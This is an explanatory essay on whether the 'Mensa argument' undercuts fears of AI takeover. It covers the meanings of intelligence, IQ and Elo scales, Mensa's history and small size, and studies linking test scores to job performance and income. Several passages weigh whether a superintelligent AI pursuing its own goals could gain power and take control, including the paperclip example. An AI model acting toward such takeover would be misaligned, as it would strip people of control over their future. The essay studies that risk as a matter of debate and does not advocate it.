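# Do differences in intelligence matter, and how large a gap between AI and people would be dangerous?

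## What is the Mensa argument, and what do its terms mean?

Many researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue that humans dominate other animals because humans are cleverer, so machines much cleverer than humans could come to dominate us. The Mensa argument is a reply to that reasoning. Mensa, a society for people who score in about the top 2 percent on intelligence tests, has little influence on world affairs, and some critics take this as a sign that a highly intelligent AI would not gain much power either.

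Katja Grace (2022) wrote in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that "MENSA isn't a major force in the world." "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which here means human extinction or a future as bad as that. Grace, writing for the research project AI Impacts, was looking for weaknesses in the usual case for such a risk. According to that case, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, most of those goals will be bad for people, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. Grace uses the line about Mensa to argue against the claim about control. By "superhuman" she means only somewhat more capable than the most capable person.

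Grace adds several other observations. Species exist at every level of intelligence, yet elephants do not rule gnats or have obviously more control over the environment than gnats do. An IQ of 130, against an average of 100, is associated with roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more income a year. Elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than the average citizen. Writers and comedians sometimes become very successful by showing off their intelligence, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich and famous. People who have done impressive intellectual work do not seem to have much better private lives than anyone else. She also anticipates the objection that people are too similar for the effects of intelligence to show, and uses chess ratings to answer it.

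The evidence for these items varies considerably in strength. The claims about income and politicians are based on measurements. Grace calls the claim about private lives anecdotal and gives no figures for the one about Mensa.

Grace also has a theoretical doubt. Money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and an AI system may have none of them. Suppose that Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David starts with more of everything else. The usual case for AI danger assumes that Charlotte will narrow the gap over time, and Grace knows of no reason to expect that.

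The full Mensa argument goes further than Grace, who does not conclude that advanced AI is safe. She thinks AI systems that together are slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. She ends by calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

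### The argument in premises

Written out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. People with very high intelligence, such as the members of Mensa, have little more power than other people.
2. So differences in intelligence among people matter little for power.
3. So intelligence in general brings little power.
4. So an AI far more intelligent than any person would gain little power, and would not be dangerous.

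Steps 2, 3 and 4 are separate claims, but people often treat them as one. Someone can believe that a clever person has hardly any advantage over an average one and still believe that humans owe their position on Earth to their intelligence. Someone can also think that intelligence usually brings little power and still fear a machine vastly more intelligent than anyone alive.

The Mensa argument rests on evidence from only a narrow range of intelligence. On a curve showing how much power goes with each level of intelligence, Mensa's members and average people are two points fairly close together, and the line between them looks almost flat. The conclusion about AI concerns a point much further along, where the curve might stay flat, climb steadily or jump. Even a steady climb could matter over that distance. Grace's income figures come to between $200 and $620 a year for each IQ point, which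 looks modest partly because the comparison covers only 30 points.

The argument applies to AI only if the effect of intelligence on power stays small even when the gap is much larger than any gap between two people. Mensa and the figures on income and politicians can't show this, because they only compare people with people.

The example of elephants and gnats comes closer, since the gap between those species is enormous. It shows that a large gap in intelligence does not produce control by itself. But elephants do not try to rule gnats, so the example is not evidence of what happens when the more intelligent side wants control and plans for it.

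*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises a more direct argument for the missing premise. Good decisions depend on predicting their consequences. Simulating the world exactly becomes exponentially more complex the further ahead a planner looks, so any planner has to use simplified models, whose errors accumulate. Past a certain point, a more intelligent planner would need exponentially more resources to see slightly further. If that holds for the decisions that bring power, the curve flattens, as the Mensa argument requires. However, this reasoning has nothing to do with Mensa, and how soon the curve flattens has to be worked out separately for each kind of task.

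Grace gives an example that points the other way. Suppose mathematical problems are graded by difficulty, and several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10. Humanity as a whole cannot solve a level 10 problem either, because adding more people who can solve level 9 problems does not help. The first AI to reach level 10 would be only mildly better than the best human mathematician, but it would surpass all of humanity at solving these problems. On tasks like this, a small step beyond the best person matters far more than a large step within the human range. Grace does not claim that the tasks that determine who holds power are of this kind.

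### Two senses of "intelligence"

The argument's second weakness is that the meaning of "intelligence" shifts along the way. Mensa selects its members by test intelligence, meaning how well they do on abstract, verbal and spatial problems compared with other people. Writers on AI risk usually mean something broader, the ability to reach one's goals across many kinds of situation, or goal-achieving ability. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter arrived at a definition of this broader kind in 2007, after comparing more than 70 existing ones.

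In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a conversation about his definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that definition made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel accepted the point. He had in effect defined intelligence as power, and by that definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Intelligence can instead be defined as something closer to what tests measure, such as skill with abstract concepts and rotated shapes. But Patel notes that "the physicists are not running the world," so intelligence in this sense is only weakly linked to power.

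Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, answer the objection in *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They grant that nerds do not run the world, but they use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. Their definition includes charisma, which comes from the brain just as engineering talent does.

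The Mensa argument must use "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If the word means test intelligence, the conclusion is that an AI with superb test scores would not gain much power from them. That may be true, but it doesn't address the worry about AI, which is about machines that are good at achieving their goals. If the word means the ability to achieve goals, Mensa is not evidence for the argument, because the society does not test applicants for charisma, political judgement or skill at building alliances. We can't infer anything from its lack of influence about people who have those qualities in abundance.

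The broad sense has a different problem, which Patel ran into. If intelligence means success at reaching goals, "more intelligence brings more power" is nearly true by definition, and we learn very little about the world from it. I think the definition avoids this problem if intelligence has to mean success across many situations, as the definition says. Much of what Stalin achieved depended on his command of a state. To measure his ability fairly, we would have to consider how well he would do from many different starting points, including poor ones, against rivals with the same resources. A person could have this kind of ability without having power, so how much power it tends to bring is again a question for evidence.

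Sceptics have also accused the other side of switching between meanings of "intelligence". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from December 2018, finds three meanings in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk: the ability to do most or all human mental tasks, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. According to the essay, no single meaning makes every step of Bostrom's argument plausible. It adds that IQ tests mostly measure mathematical, spatial and verbal skills, which are quite different from prediction and planning.

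Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a related objection, that the standard argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think the first premise needs general intelligence, the full set of human mental abilities and more, while the second needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They argue that a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, so it might well drop a destructive one. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might resemble today's game-playing programs, which play Go far better than people do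 but pose no threat to anyone.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He uses the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could consider whether to adopt a better goal, but its only standard for "better" would be the number of paperclips, so in most situations it would keep its original goal. Häggström admits that this reasoning could fail if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, but he doubts that there are.

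This dispute is about what an AI would want, while the Mensa argument is about what an AI could get, so the two pairs of terms do not match exactly. Häggström's solution, which is to pick one meaning and check that every premise holds under it, still applies to the Mensa argument. Goal-achieving ability is the meaning on which the worry about AI depends.

That choice also puts a burden on people who fear AI, because they cannot simply infer the broader ability from a machine's test results. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an excellent IQ test result does not justify assuming that an AI has broad capacities outside that kind of task. Similarly, Patel argues that developers make AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks is not closely correlated with power. He does not deny that a digital mind could have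 a politician's skills and drives.

### What IQ and Elo ratings measure

A "gap" between AI and people suggests a scale that can measure both. IQ is a poor candidate because an IQ score compares a person's test result with other people's. Test makers fit the scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual unit of spread, of 15 points. About one person in 44 scores above 130, which is two standard deviations above average, and about one in 740 scores above 145.

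Because IQ ranks people, "twice the IQ" has no meaning. The scale has no zero point that represents an absence of intelligence, and its average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. Take two people with scores of 140 and 70. If the test makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people, with the same abilities, would score about 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6 instead of 2.

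IQ scores also stop being meaningful at the top of the scale. On the bell curve, a score of 200 would belong to one person in about 76 billion, which is many times the number of people alive. An "IQ of 1,000" for an AI would mean only that it does better on the test than everybody. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses an extended scale to picture AI progress, with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30 and Einstein at 200, but warns that IQ does not work like that. For the same reason, nobody can extrapolate Grace's dollars per IQ point to an AI.

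The Elo rating, which chess players use, suits the question better because it describes what happens when two sides meet. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. With equal ratings D is 0 and E is one half. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

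| Rating lead | Expected score per game | Ratio of the two players' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | about 3 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

The expected score depends only on the difference between two players' Elo ratings. A player rated 1,200 has the same expected score against one rated 1,000 as a player rated 2,800 has against one rated 2,600, and "twice the Elo" means as little as "twice the IQ". But programs can play against people and each other, so the scale continues past the best human, and a 200-point lead predicts the same score there. A moderate advantage also adds up over repeated games. Leaving draws aside, a player who wins 76 percent of single games will win a majority of eleven games about 97 percent of the time.

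An Elo rating covers only one game, though, and a chess rating doesn't measure skill at raising money or winning votes. Chess also gives both players the same pieces at the start. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people about power for a similar reason, because their designers meant them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He argues that power in politics comes more from the authority and trust to get many people to work together.

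## Does Mensa's lack of influence show that intelligence matters little?

Mensa's lack of influence is weak evidence that intelligence matters little, because only about one in a thousand of the people who qualify belong to it and its constitution forbids nearly all political action. The evidence would be much stronger if Mensa contained most of the world's cleverest people and had tried hard to gain influence.

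### What Mensa set out to do

Mensa began with a chance conversation on a train between Lancelot Ware, a former scientist who was studying law at Oxford, and Roland Berrill, an Australian who lived on his investments. According to Mensa International's *A Brief History*, they talked about a radio broadcast in which the psychologist Cyril Burt had proposed gathering a group of highly intelligent people to solve post-war problems. Berrill later scored in the top 1 percent on an intelligence test that Ware gave him. The two men founded Mensa in Oxford on 1 October 1946.

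Accounts differ on whether Mensa's founders meant it to advise governments. The Los Angeles Times' *Victor Serebriakoff; Built Mensa Into 100,000-Member Organization* (2000), an obituary of the man who led the society for decades, reports that the founders imagined a panel of gifted people serving as a think tank for governments and others. McGuinness's newspaper column *Mensa* (2000) describes a similar hope that the most intelligent people, once brought together, would have an overwhelming influence for good. But The Irish Times' *Co-founder of Mensa for people with high IQs*, an obituary of Ware, says the aim was humbler, to assess people's intelligence and find out what the cleverest had in common. Mensa International has described the original society as non-political, with members who wanted to enjoy each other's company. The think-tank account fits Burt's broadcast, so at least some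 early members probably hoped for influence, but the evidence is second-hand and dates from decades later.

Mensa did most of its growing after it had given up on collective influence. The Los Angeles Times describes early Mensa as more like a black-tie dinner club, which Berrill nearly destroyed by presenting his own odd opinions as the society's. Four people came to the annual dinner in 1954. The secretary suggested that Mensa give up its pretensions and be "just a group of friends who like to meet." Victor Serebriakoff took over instead. He introduced a supervised entrance test, recruited widely, and oversaw a change to the constitution that stopped Mensa from taking stands on issues, so that members would not leave over them again.

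Mensa International's *The Constitution of Mensa* (2023) still bars Mensa from expressing opinions as an organisation and from having political or religious affiliations. The only political action Mensa may take is to publish the results of its investigations. The constitution lists three purposes: to identify and foster human intelligence for the benefit of humanity, encourage research into intelligence, and give members a stimulating intellectual and social environment. Mensa International's *Bylaws* (2026) allow it one opinion, that its own goals are worth pursuing.

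Members may say and do what they like as individuals, as long as they do not claim to speak for the society. A member who runs a large company or enters government therefore adds nothing to Mensa's own influence. Ware, for example, sat on two county councils and was a governor of Imperial College and the London School of Economics, but those positions would not count as Mensa's power.

Local branches have faced the same limits. In the late 1970s Lendon Best, treasurer of the San Diego chapter, told the San Diego Reader (*If I only had a brain*) that members might find solutions to the world's problems but had no political power to carry them out. He also said that any stand the chapter took would alienate many of its members. Only 200 to 300 of the chapter's 1,200 members were active, and they spent their time on discussion groups, snooker and happy hours.

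### How small the high-IQ societies are

Mensa's only entry requirement is a score in the top 2 percent on an approved, supervised test. Mensa International's *We are Mensa* reports around 150,000 members in more than 90 countries. Two percent of the world's population of about 8.2 billion is roughly 164 million people, so about 0.09 percent of those who would qualify are members. This percentage is rough because the 164 million include small children and many people who have never had the chance to take an approved test. But even in the United States, where Mensa has nearly 50,000 members, fewer than 1 percent of those who would qualify are members.

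Societies stricter than Mensa are much smaller. The Triple Nine Society, founded in 1978, accepts the top 0.1 percent and has about 2,000 members. The Prometheus Society accepts one person in 30,000. In October 2020 it had fewer than three dozen members, down from well over 100 at its peak. Scientific American's *When High IQs Hang Out* also describes the Mega Society, which accepts one person in a million, and the Grail Society, which claims to accept one in 100 billion and had no members or applicants.

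| Society | Who qualifies | Number who qualify worldwide | Members | Share who belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mensa | 1 in 50 | 164 million | about 150,000 | 0.09% |
| Triple Nine | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | about 2,000 | 0.02% |
| Prometheus | 1 in 30,000 | about 270,000 | fewer than 36 | 0.01% |

The stricter the entry requirement, the smaller the share of qualified people who join. Three dozen people scattered around the world would be unlikely to become a major political force, whatever their abilities.

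Mensa has the same problem of size. Suppose intelligence matters so much that each of Mensa's 150,000 members has ten times the influence of the average person. Together they would have as much influence as 1.5 million average people, which is about 0.02 percent of the world's total and too little for anyone to notice. For Mensa's members to hold even 1 percent of the world's influence, each would need nearly 550 times the average.

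If all 164 million people who qualify for Mensa also had ten times the average influence, they would hold 20 percent of the world's total, and Mensa would look as unimportant as it does today. We therefore can't tell from Mensa's lack of influence whether the people who qualify for it have that much influence.

### Who joins, and who doesn't

Mensa's members are also not a random sample of people with high scores. They chose to take a test and pay dues, and they mostly say they joined for company. Serebriakoff said in 1965 that people joined because others made them feel like misfits. An officer of the Prometheus Society told Scientific American that many people called themselves aliens until they found such a group. Members in San Diego described being the class "egghead" as children, and the chapter's president thought that those who never came to events probably kept their membership as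 an ego boost.

People with many clever colleagues or very little free time have less reason to join Mensa. There are no good figures on the size of this effect, but the San Diego Reader met two people who fit the pattern. One, who worked in broadcasting, passed the test and went to lunches for about three months. He declined to join because he wanted to discuss the meaning of the universe and the members were talking about recipes for beef stroganoff. The other, a professor of geophysics, enjoyed the happy hours and suspected that he could easily qualify, but had not joined. He asked the reporter not to name him because the frivolity would clash with the seriousness of his job.

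A fairly mild preference of this kind would change the membership a lot. Suppose half of all high scorers have demanding careers and join at a third of the rate of the other half. Only a quarter of members would then have demanding careers, and someone who knew high scorers only through Mensa would conclude that they tend to be unambitious.

McGuinness may have made this mistake. He knew many members because his brother had helped to found the Australian branch, and he concluded that high intelligence "correlates in no way" with being a good or stable person, having charisma or understanding others. Even if that was true of the members he had met, it might not be true of clever people in general.

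Psychologists who study Mensa's members face the same difficulty. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* used the HEXACO inventory, a questionnaire about six broad personality traits, and found that members differed substantially from reference samples. The researchers warned that Mensa members may not represent all gifted people, because little is known about which traits lead someone to consider joining. They also didn't know how intelligent the people in the reference samples were. The differences might come from high intelligence, from the traits that lead people to join Mensa, or from both. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a third group of people who score just as highly but never joined.

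Researchers recruit from Mensa anyway because the alternatives are expensive. A random sample of 1,000 people would contain only about 20 who qualify. The Dutch study *How can wellbeing at work and sustainable employability of gifted workers* used Mensa membership instead of measuring IQ because an intelligence test takes about three hours and is expensive. According to *An Investigation of the Relationship between Personality, Cognitive Ability, and Work Engagement*, the practice began with a researcher who saw how hard it was to find people with high IQs in public samples.

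In Egeland's *Emotion Perception in Members of Norwegian Mensa*, members were better than a community sample at judging emotions from moving points of light that traced a human body. Egeland also checked whether ability varied more among the members, with some reading emotions unusually badly, and found no evidence of this. These results are some evidence against the idea that clever people lack power because they are bad with others.

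However, Vaskinn (2019), in a commentary on *Emotion Perception in Members of Norwegian Mensa*, points out that the test has no independently correct answers. It scores each response by how many people in a reference group of 101 healthy Norwegians chose it, so a high score means agreement with that group.

*Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Hypersensitivity in Gifted Individuals* suggests that Mensa members may be better at reasoning about things than about people. This is compatible with the Norwegian finding, because someone can be better than average with people and better still with numbers. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies that found correlations of 0.29 and 0.35 between emotional intelligence and two kinds of test intelligence, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Together, this paper and the Norwegian study give some reason to doubt McGuinness's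 "in no way", but neither measured whether members can persuade or lead anybody.

### How much Mensa counts as evidence

A fact supports one theory over another to the extent that the first theory makes it more probable. So to judge the Mensa argument, we should compare how likely Mensa would be to lack influence if intelligence mattered greatly for power with how likely that would be if intelligence mattered little.

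Whether intelligence matters greatly or little, a social club that attracts one in a thousand of the people who qualify, chooses them by test score alone and bans collective opinions will almost certainly have little influence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a club would stay obscure 95 times in 100 if intelligence mattered greatly and 99 times in 100 if it mattered little. Someone who first thought the two theories equally likely, and then learned that Mensa is obscure, should move from 50 percent to 51 percent in favour of the theory that intelligence matters little.

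A better test would be a society that recruited very able people who wanted power and had them work together to gain it for fifty years. Continued obscurity would be much more surprising if intelligence matters greatly than if it matters little. If the chance of that result were 30 in 100 in the first case and 90 in 100 in the second, the same person should go from 50 percent to 75 percent confident that intelligence matters little.

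Mensa's early years come closest to such an experiment, if its founders really did want to advise governments. But the society had only about 150 members in the 1950s, and it chose them by a test of reasoning, not for skill at politics. The attempt failed mainly because one founder kept speaking for everyone else. We can learn something from this about how hard it is to hold a group together, but very little about what intelligence can do.

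### The 164 million who qualify

A sceptic can make a serious objection without relying on Mensa. About 164 million people have IQs in the top 2 percent, more than the population of Russia. They have no party or army, and they do not rule the world as a group, as they ought to if ability were enough for power. Ability therefore doesn't give a group power unless the group also has a common purpose and organisation.

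This is a better argument because it avoids the problems of size and self-selection. It is also right about groups. A high score gives people very little to agree on, as Mensa's history illustrates. In 1961 a large majority of its members voted against even writing a formal constitution. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Measuring Intellect*, the board of British Mensa dismissed its chairwoman, Julie Baxter, and the members then voted to reinstate her. When the board again declared no confidence in her, she resigned and announced plans for a rival society that would take account of emotional intelligence.

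Intelligence may still be useful to individuals even if intelligent people have little influence as a group. Height is a great advantage in basketball, but tall people do not win championships as a group because they play for opposing teams. Very intelligent people could similarly hold a large share of the world's money and high offices while competing with each other for them. Finding out whether they do requires looking at the careers of individual high scorers, not at whether they act as a group.

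The objection means that anyone who argues that a very intelligent AI would be dangerous also has to explain where its purpose and organisation would come from, because high ability does not provide either by itself. The 164 million are strangers who want different things, and many of them do not want power. A single AI system that pursued one goal would not have to reach agreement with millions of others like it, but it would still need some way to get people, money or machines to work for that goal.

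## How much do differences in intelligence change what people achieve?

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to do better at work, earn more and produce more research. The correlations mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.5, and the advantage continues well into the top 1 percent of scores. Yet the top earners, chief executives and members of parliament whom researchers have studied average only about 10 to 15 IQ points above the general population. With a moderate correlation, high scorers are more likely to succeed, but most top positions still go to people with less remarkable scores because there are so many more such people.

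All of this evidence is correlational. Researchers cannot raise some people's intelligence at random and follow their careers, so they compare people who already differ. In the studies of income, research and high office, people mostly took the test years before researchers measured the outcome, so success cannot have raised the scores. But something else may have contributed to both. For example, parents who help a child score well may also help the child find a good job, which would explain part of the link between scores and success.

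### Performance at work

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gives the best-known estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance, 0.51. The figure is for jobs of medium complexity and comes from studies by the US Employment Service, which gave its General Aptitude Test Battery to workers in hundreds of jobs. Most of these studies compared current employees' scores with their supervisors' ratings.

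The raw correlation in those jobs averaged only 0.28. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), trace how two corrections turned it into 0.51. The first allows for errors in the ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and their disagreement hides part of the real relationship between ability and performance. If two sets of ratings correlate at 0.60, the usual remedy is to divide the raw correlation by the square root of that number:

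0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36

The second correction, for range restriction, caused the dispute. Employees have already passed some kind of selection, so their scores may vary less than applicants' scores, and a narrow range weakens a correlation. For example, height predicts success poorly among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall. Schmidt and Hunter relied on a 1983 analysis in which Hunter estimated that applicants' scores were spread 1.5 times as widely as employees' scores. Correcting for this raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.51.

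Sackett and colleagues reject the second correction because employers had chosen these workers by other methods, such as interviews, rather than by the test. Those methods narrow the range of test scores only if they favour the same people as the test. Correlations between selection methods rarely exceed 0.5. At that level the spread of test scores shrinks by a tenth at most, unless the employer hires one applicant in ten or fewer. The spread would shrink as much as Hunter estimated only if the other method correlated with the test at 0.80 or more. Sackett and colleagues therefore kept only the first correction. They combined the American studies with two reviews of European and British ones and arrived at a correlation of 0.31 for ability tests. The same approach gave 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions.

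Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that this argument replaces data with an assumption. Hunter had compared the spread of scores in every sample, which the test's manual lists, with the spread in the whole working population, and the employees' scores did vary less. Hiring is only one possible reason, since people also move towards jobs that suit them, lose jobs they do badly and are promoted out of jobs they do well. Another critique, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, notes that the spread of employees' scores is typically about 70 percent of the unrestricted spread on cognitive tests, compared with about 90 percent on personality tests.

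In their reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett's team favour the correction whenever researchers have the information it requires, but most studies do not record how the employer originally chose its workers. The team think large restriction is uncommon and that leaving out the correction usually makes the estimate only a little too low.

Ones and Viswesvaran recommend a more elaborate correction that gives much higher figures than Schmidt and Hunter's. Their table for different kinds of job shows a pattern that doesn't depend on who is right about corrections.

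| Type of job | Raw correlation | After the correction that Ones and Viswesvaran recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Technical and skilled | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Semi-skilled | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 0.13 | 0.39 |

In both columns, ability matters more in complex jobs than in simple ones. The raw correlation for professionals and managers is about two and a half times the one for unskilled workers. If the pattern holds for positions of power, ability should matter at least as much there as in an average job, though none of these studies covered heads of government or owners of large companies.

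More recent data give lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The raw correlation was 0.16, and corrections raised it to 0.22. Ones and Viswesvaran had criticised an early version of this analysis. They suspect that, because most specialists agreed by 2000 that ability tests worked, later researchers mainly published exceptions or studies that promoted newer tests.

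The two sides are partly answering different questions. Employers want to know how well a test distinguishes between job applicants. The Mensa argument is about everybody, including people who would never apply for a demanding job or would not get it. Studies of employees leave those people out, so the correlations of 0.22 and 0.31 are probably too low for the Mensa argument, though nobody knows by how much. If the true correlation is between 0.2 and 0.5, a person two standard deviations above average in ability can be expected to perform between 0.4 and 1 standard deviation above average at work.

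### Income and wealth

Supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of power, and income is a somewhat better one. *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) used data on 7,403 Americans whom a survey had followed since 1979. They had taken an aptitude test in their youth and were now in their forties. Their test scores correlated at about 0.30 with income. With other characteristics held constant, each extra IQ point was associated with roughly $200 to $600 more income a year, the range that Grace uses.

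The link with wealth was weaker, with a correlation of about 0.16 between scores and net worth, and it disappeared once Zagorsky held other characteristics constant. This gives the Mensa argument some support, because a fortune buys more influence than a salary does. However, holding other characteristics constant can hide part of an effect. If clever people become richer because they stay in education longer, comparing people with equal schooling leaves out that benefit.

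### What a correlation of 0.3 means

A correlation of 0.3 sounds small, and by the usual measure it is, since differences in one quantity account for only 9 percent of the variation in the other. It still has large effects on who reaches the top. Suppose that ability and success both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. Measure both in standard deviations from the average. People with ability *a* then have an average success of 0.3 × *a*, and their individual results vary around that average with a standard deviation of

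√(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954

Suppose the correlation between intelligence and success is 0.3. Someone with an IQ of 130 is 2 standard deviations above average in intelligence, so they can expect to be 0.6 standard deviations above average in success. The top 1 percent of outcomes starts at 2.33 standard deviations, so they have to beat that expectation by 1.73. Success among people of equal intelligence has a standard deviation of 0.954, which means about 3.5 percent of people with an IQ of 130 will reach the top 1 percent. People of average intelligence have to beat their expectation by the full 2.33, and only 0.7 percent do. Someone with an IQ of 130 is therefore nearly five times as likely to reach the top 1 percent as someone of average intelligence.

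The same rule works in the other direction, from success to ability. Someone at the one-in-a-million level of success is 4.75 standard deviations above average, so their expected ability is 0.3 × 4.75, or 1.43 standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of about 121, which roughly one person in 13 matches or exceeds. Only about 27 percent of people at this level of success would have an IQ above 130, and only about one in 4,000 would also be one in a million in intelligence.

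The two results are consistent because exceptional ability is rare. People with IQs above 130 make up 2.3 percent of the population and, in this example, about a tenth of the top 1 percent. That is more than four times their share of the population, yet about nine in ten people at the top have lower scores. Someone who looked only at the people at the top might conclude that intelligence hardly matters.

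The size of the correlation makes a considerable difference, as the table shows. Its three rows roughly match the competing estimates for job performance.

| Correlation | Chance of reaching the top 1% with an IQ of 130 | Chance with an IQ of 100 | Expected IQ at the one-in-a-million level of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5% | 0.9% | 114 |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 121 |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 136 |

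Even if the correlation between intelligence and success were 0.5, the most successful people would on average be far from the most intelligent. High intelligence gives a larger relative advantage at rarer levels of success. With a correlation of 0.3, someone with an IQ of 130 is about 21 times as likely as someone with an average IQ to reach a one-in-a-million level of success, although the chance is still only about 7 in a million.

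A few people earn enormous amounts, so real incomes do not follow a bell curve. This has a limited effect on the calculation, which uses only people's rank. The calculation also assumes that ability and success are as strongly related at the extremes as elsewhere, which is more doubtful. Studies of large populations can partly test this assumption.

### Do the benefits stop at high scores?

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) found no threshold above which higher intelligence scores stopped being useful, and no harm from high ability. This contradicts the popular view that intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120. They used data from four representative groups in the United States and Britain, 48,558 people in total, whom researchers had followed from youth. For each outcome in education, work, health and social life, they compared how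 well its relationship to scores fit a straight line and a curve that could flatten or turn down. The curves explained on average only a tenth of a percentage point more of the variation than the straight lines did.

A straight-line relationship with ability explained almost none of the variation in some outcomes and about a quarter in others, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Representative samples contain few people with extreme scores. On a bell curve, only about 65 of the 48,558 people would have an IQ above 145, so these data are weak evidence about anyone beyond that point.

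A Swedish study seems to contradict these results. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of roughly 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages.

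Ability also levelled off, though less clearly, among men in prestigious occupations. According to Linköping University (2023), where one of the researchers works, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability. The researchers suggest that family background and luck determine who is most successful. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

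The Swedish result is compatible with the findings of Brown, Wai and Chabris, because they looked at how well people do at each level of ability, while Keuschnigg and his colleagues looked at how able people are at each level of pay. Greater ability can keep improving a person's prospects even if the very best paid are no cleverer than the merely well paid.

Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post, uses a model that Denrell and Liu published in 2012 to explain how this could happen. Simulated people go through a series of trials. Skill raises their chance of success in each trial, but so does earlier success, much as a lucky first job can open up a career. The most skilled would succeed nearly every time anyway, so early luck helps them much less than it helps people with moderate skill, who are also far more numerous. When earlier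 success raises the chance of later success strongly enough, the people with the most successes are on average slightly less skilled than those in the next group down.

However, the Swedish plateau does not appear in neighbouring countries. In a preliminary paper, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis for Finland, where the army also tests conscripts. His strictest sample had 336,000 men with a test result and eleven years of earnings, from age 35 to 45. His graph looks much like the Swedish one up to the top tenth of earners. Above that point, ability keeps rising with earnings, and the rise gets steeper.

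In Terviö's data, men in the 80th percentile of earnings had an average test result around the 60th percentile, men in the 90th around the 68th, and men in the top 1 percent around the 80th. A simple bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.4 between test results and earnings would give 60, 65 and 78. The faster rise in test results near the top needs no special explanation, because neighbouring percentiles are further apart, in standard deviations, towards the ends of any bell curve.

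Terviö also reversed the question, as Brown, Wai and Chabris did, and found that average earnings rose almost linearly with test scores from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and slightly faster above that.

A later study covered more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found nearly the same pattern in both countries (its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, 2024). Men in the top 1 percent of earnings scored on average one standard deviation above men with median earnings. Some men with high scores earned very little. Hardly any men with the lowest scores were among the top earners, which suggests that very low ability keeps people out of the best-paid jobs.

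The reason Sweden differs is unclear. Terviö suggests that the two countries' records may separate earnings from investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich. Future top earners in Sweden may also have put less effort into the test. He could not think of an economic mechanism that would produce a plateau in one country but not the other. The Finnish records replace the highest wages with a typical value for the top 1 percent, but that would tend to hide a rise at the top, not create one. Because two large populations show no plateau and the Swedish sample is smaller, the plateau looks more like a peculiarity of Sweden or its data than a general rule.

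The studies disagree about whether there is a plateau, but they roughly agree that the best-paid 1 percent score about one standard deviation above the middle of the population, which matters more for the Mensa argument. In Finland, only 29 percent of the best-paid 1 percent were in the highest of the test's nine bands, which by design starts at an IQ of about 126.

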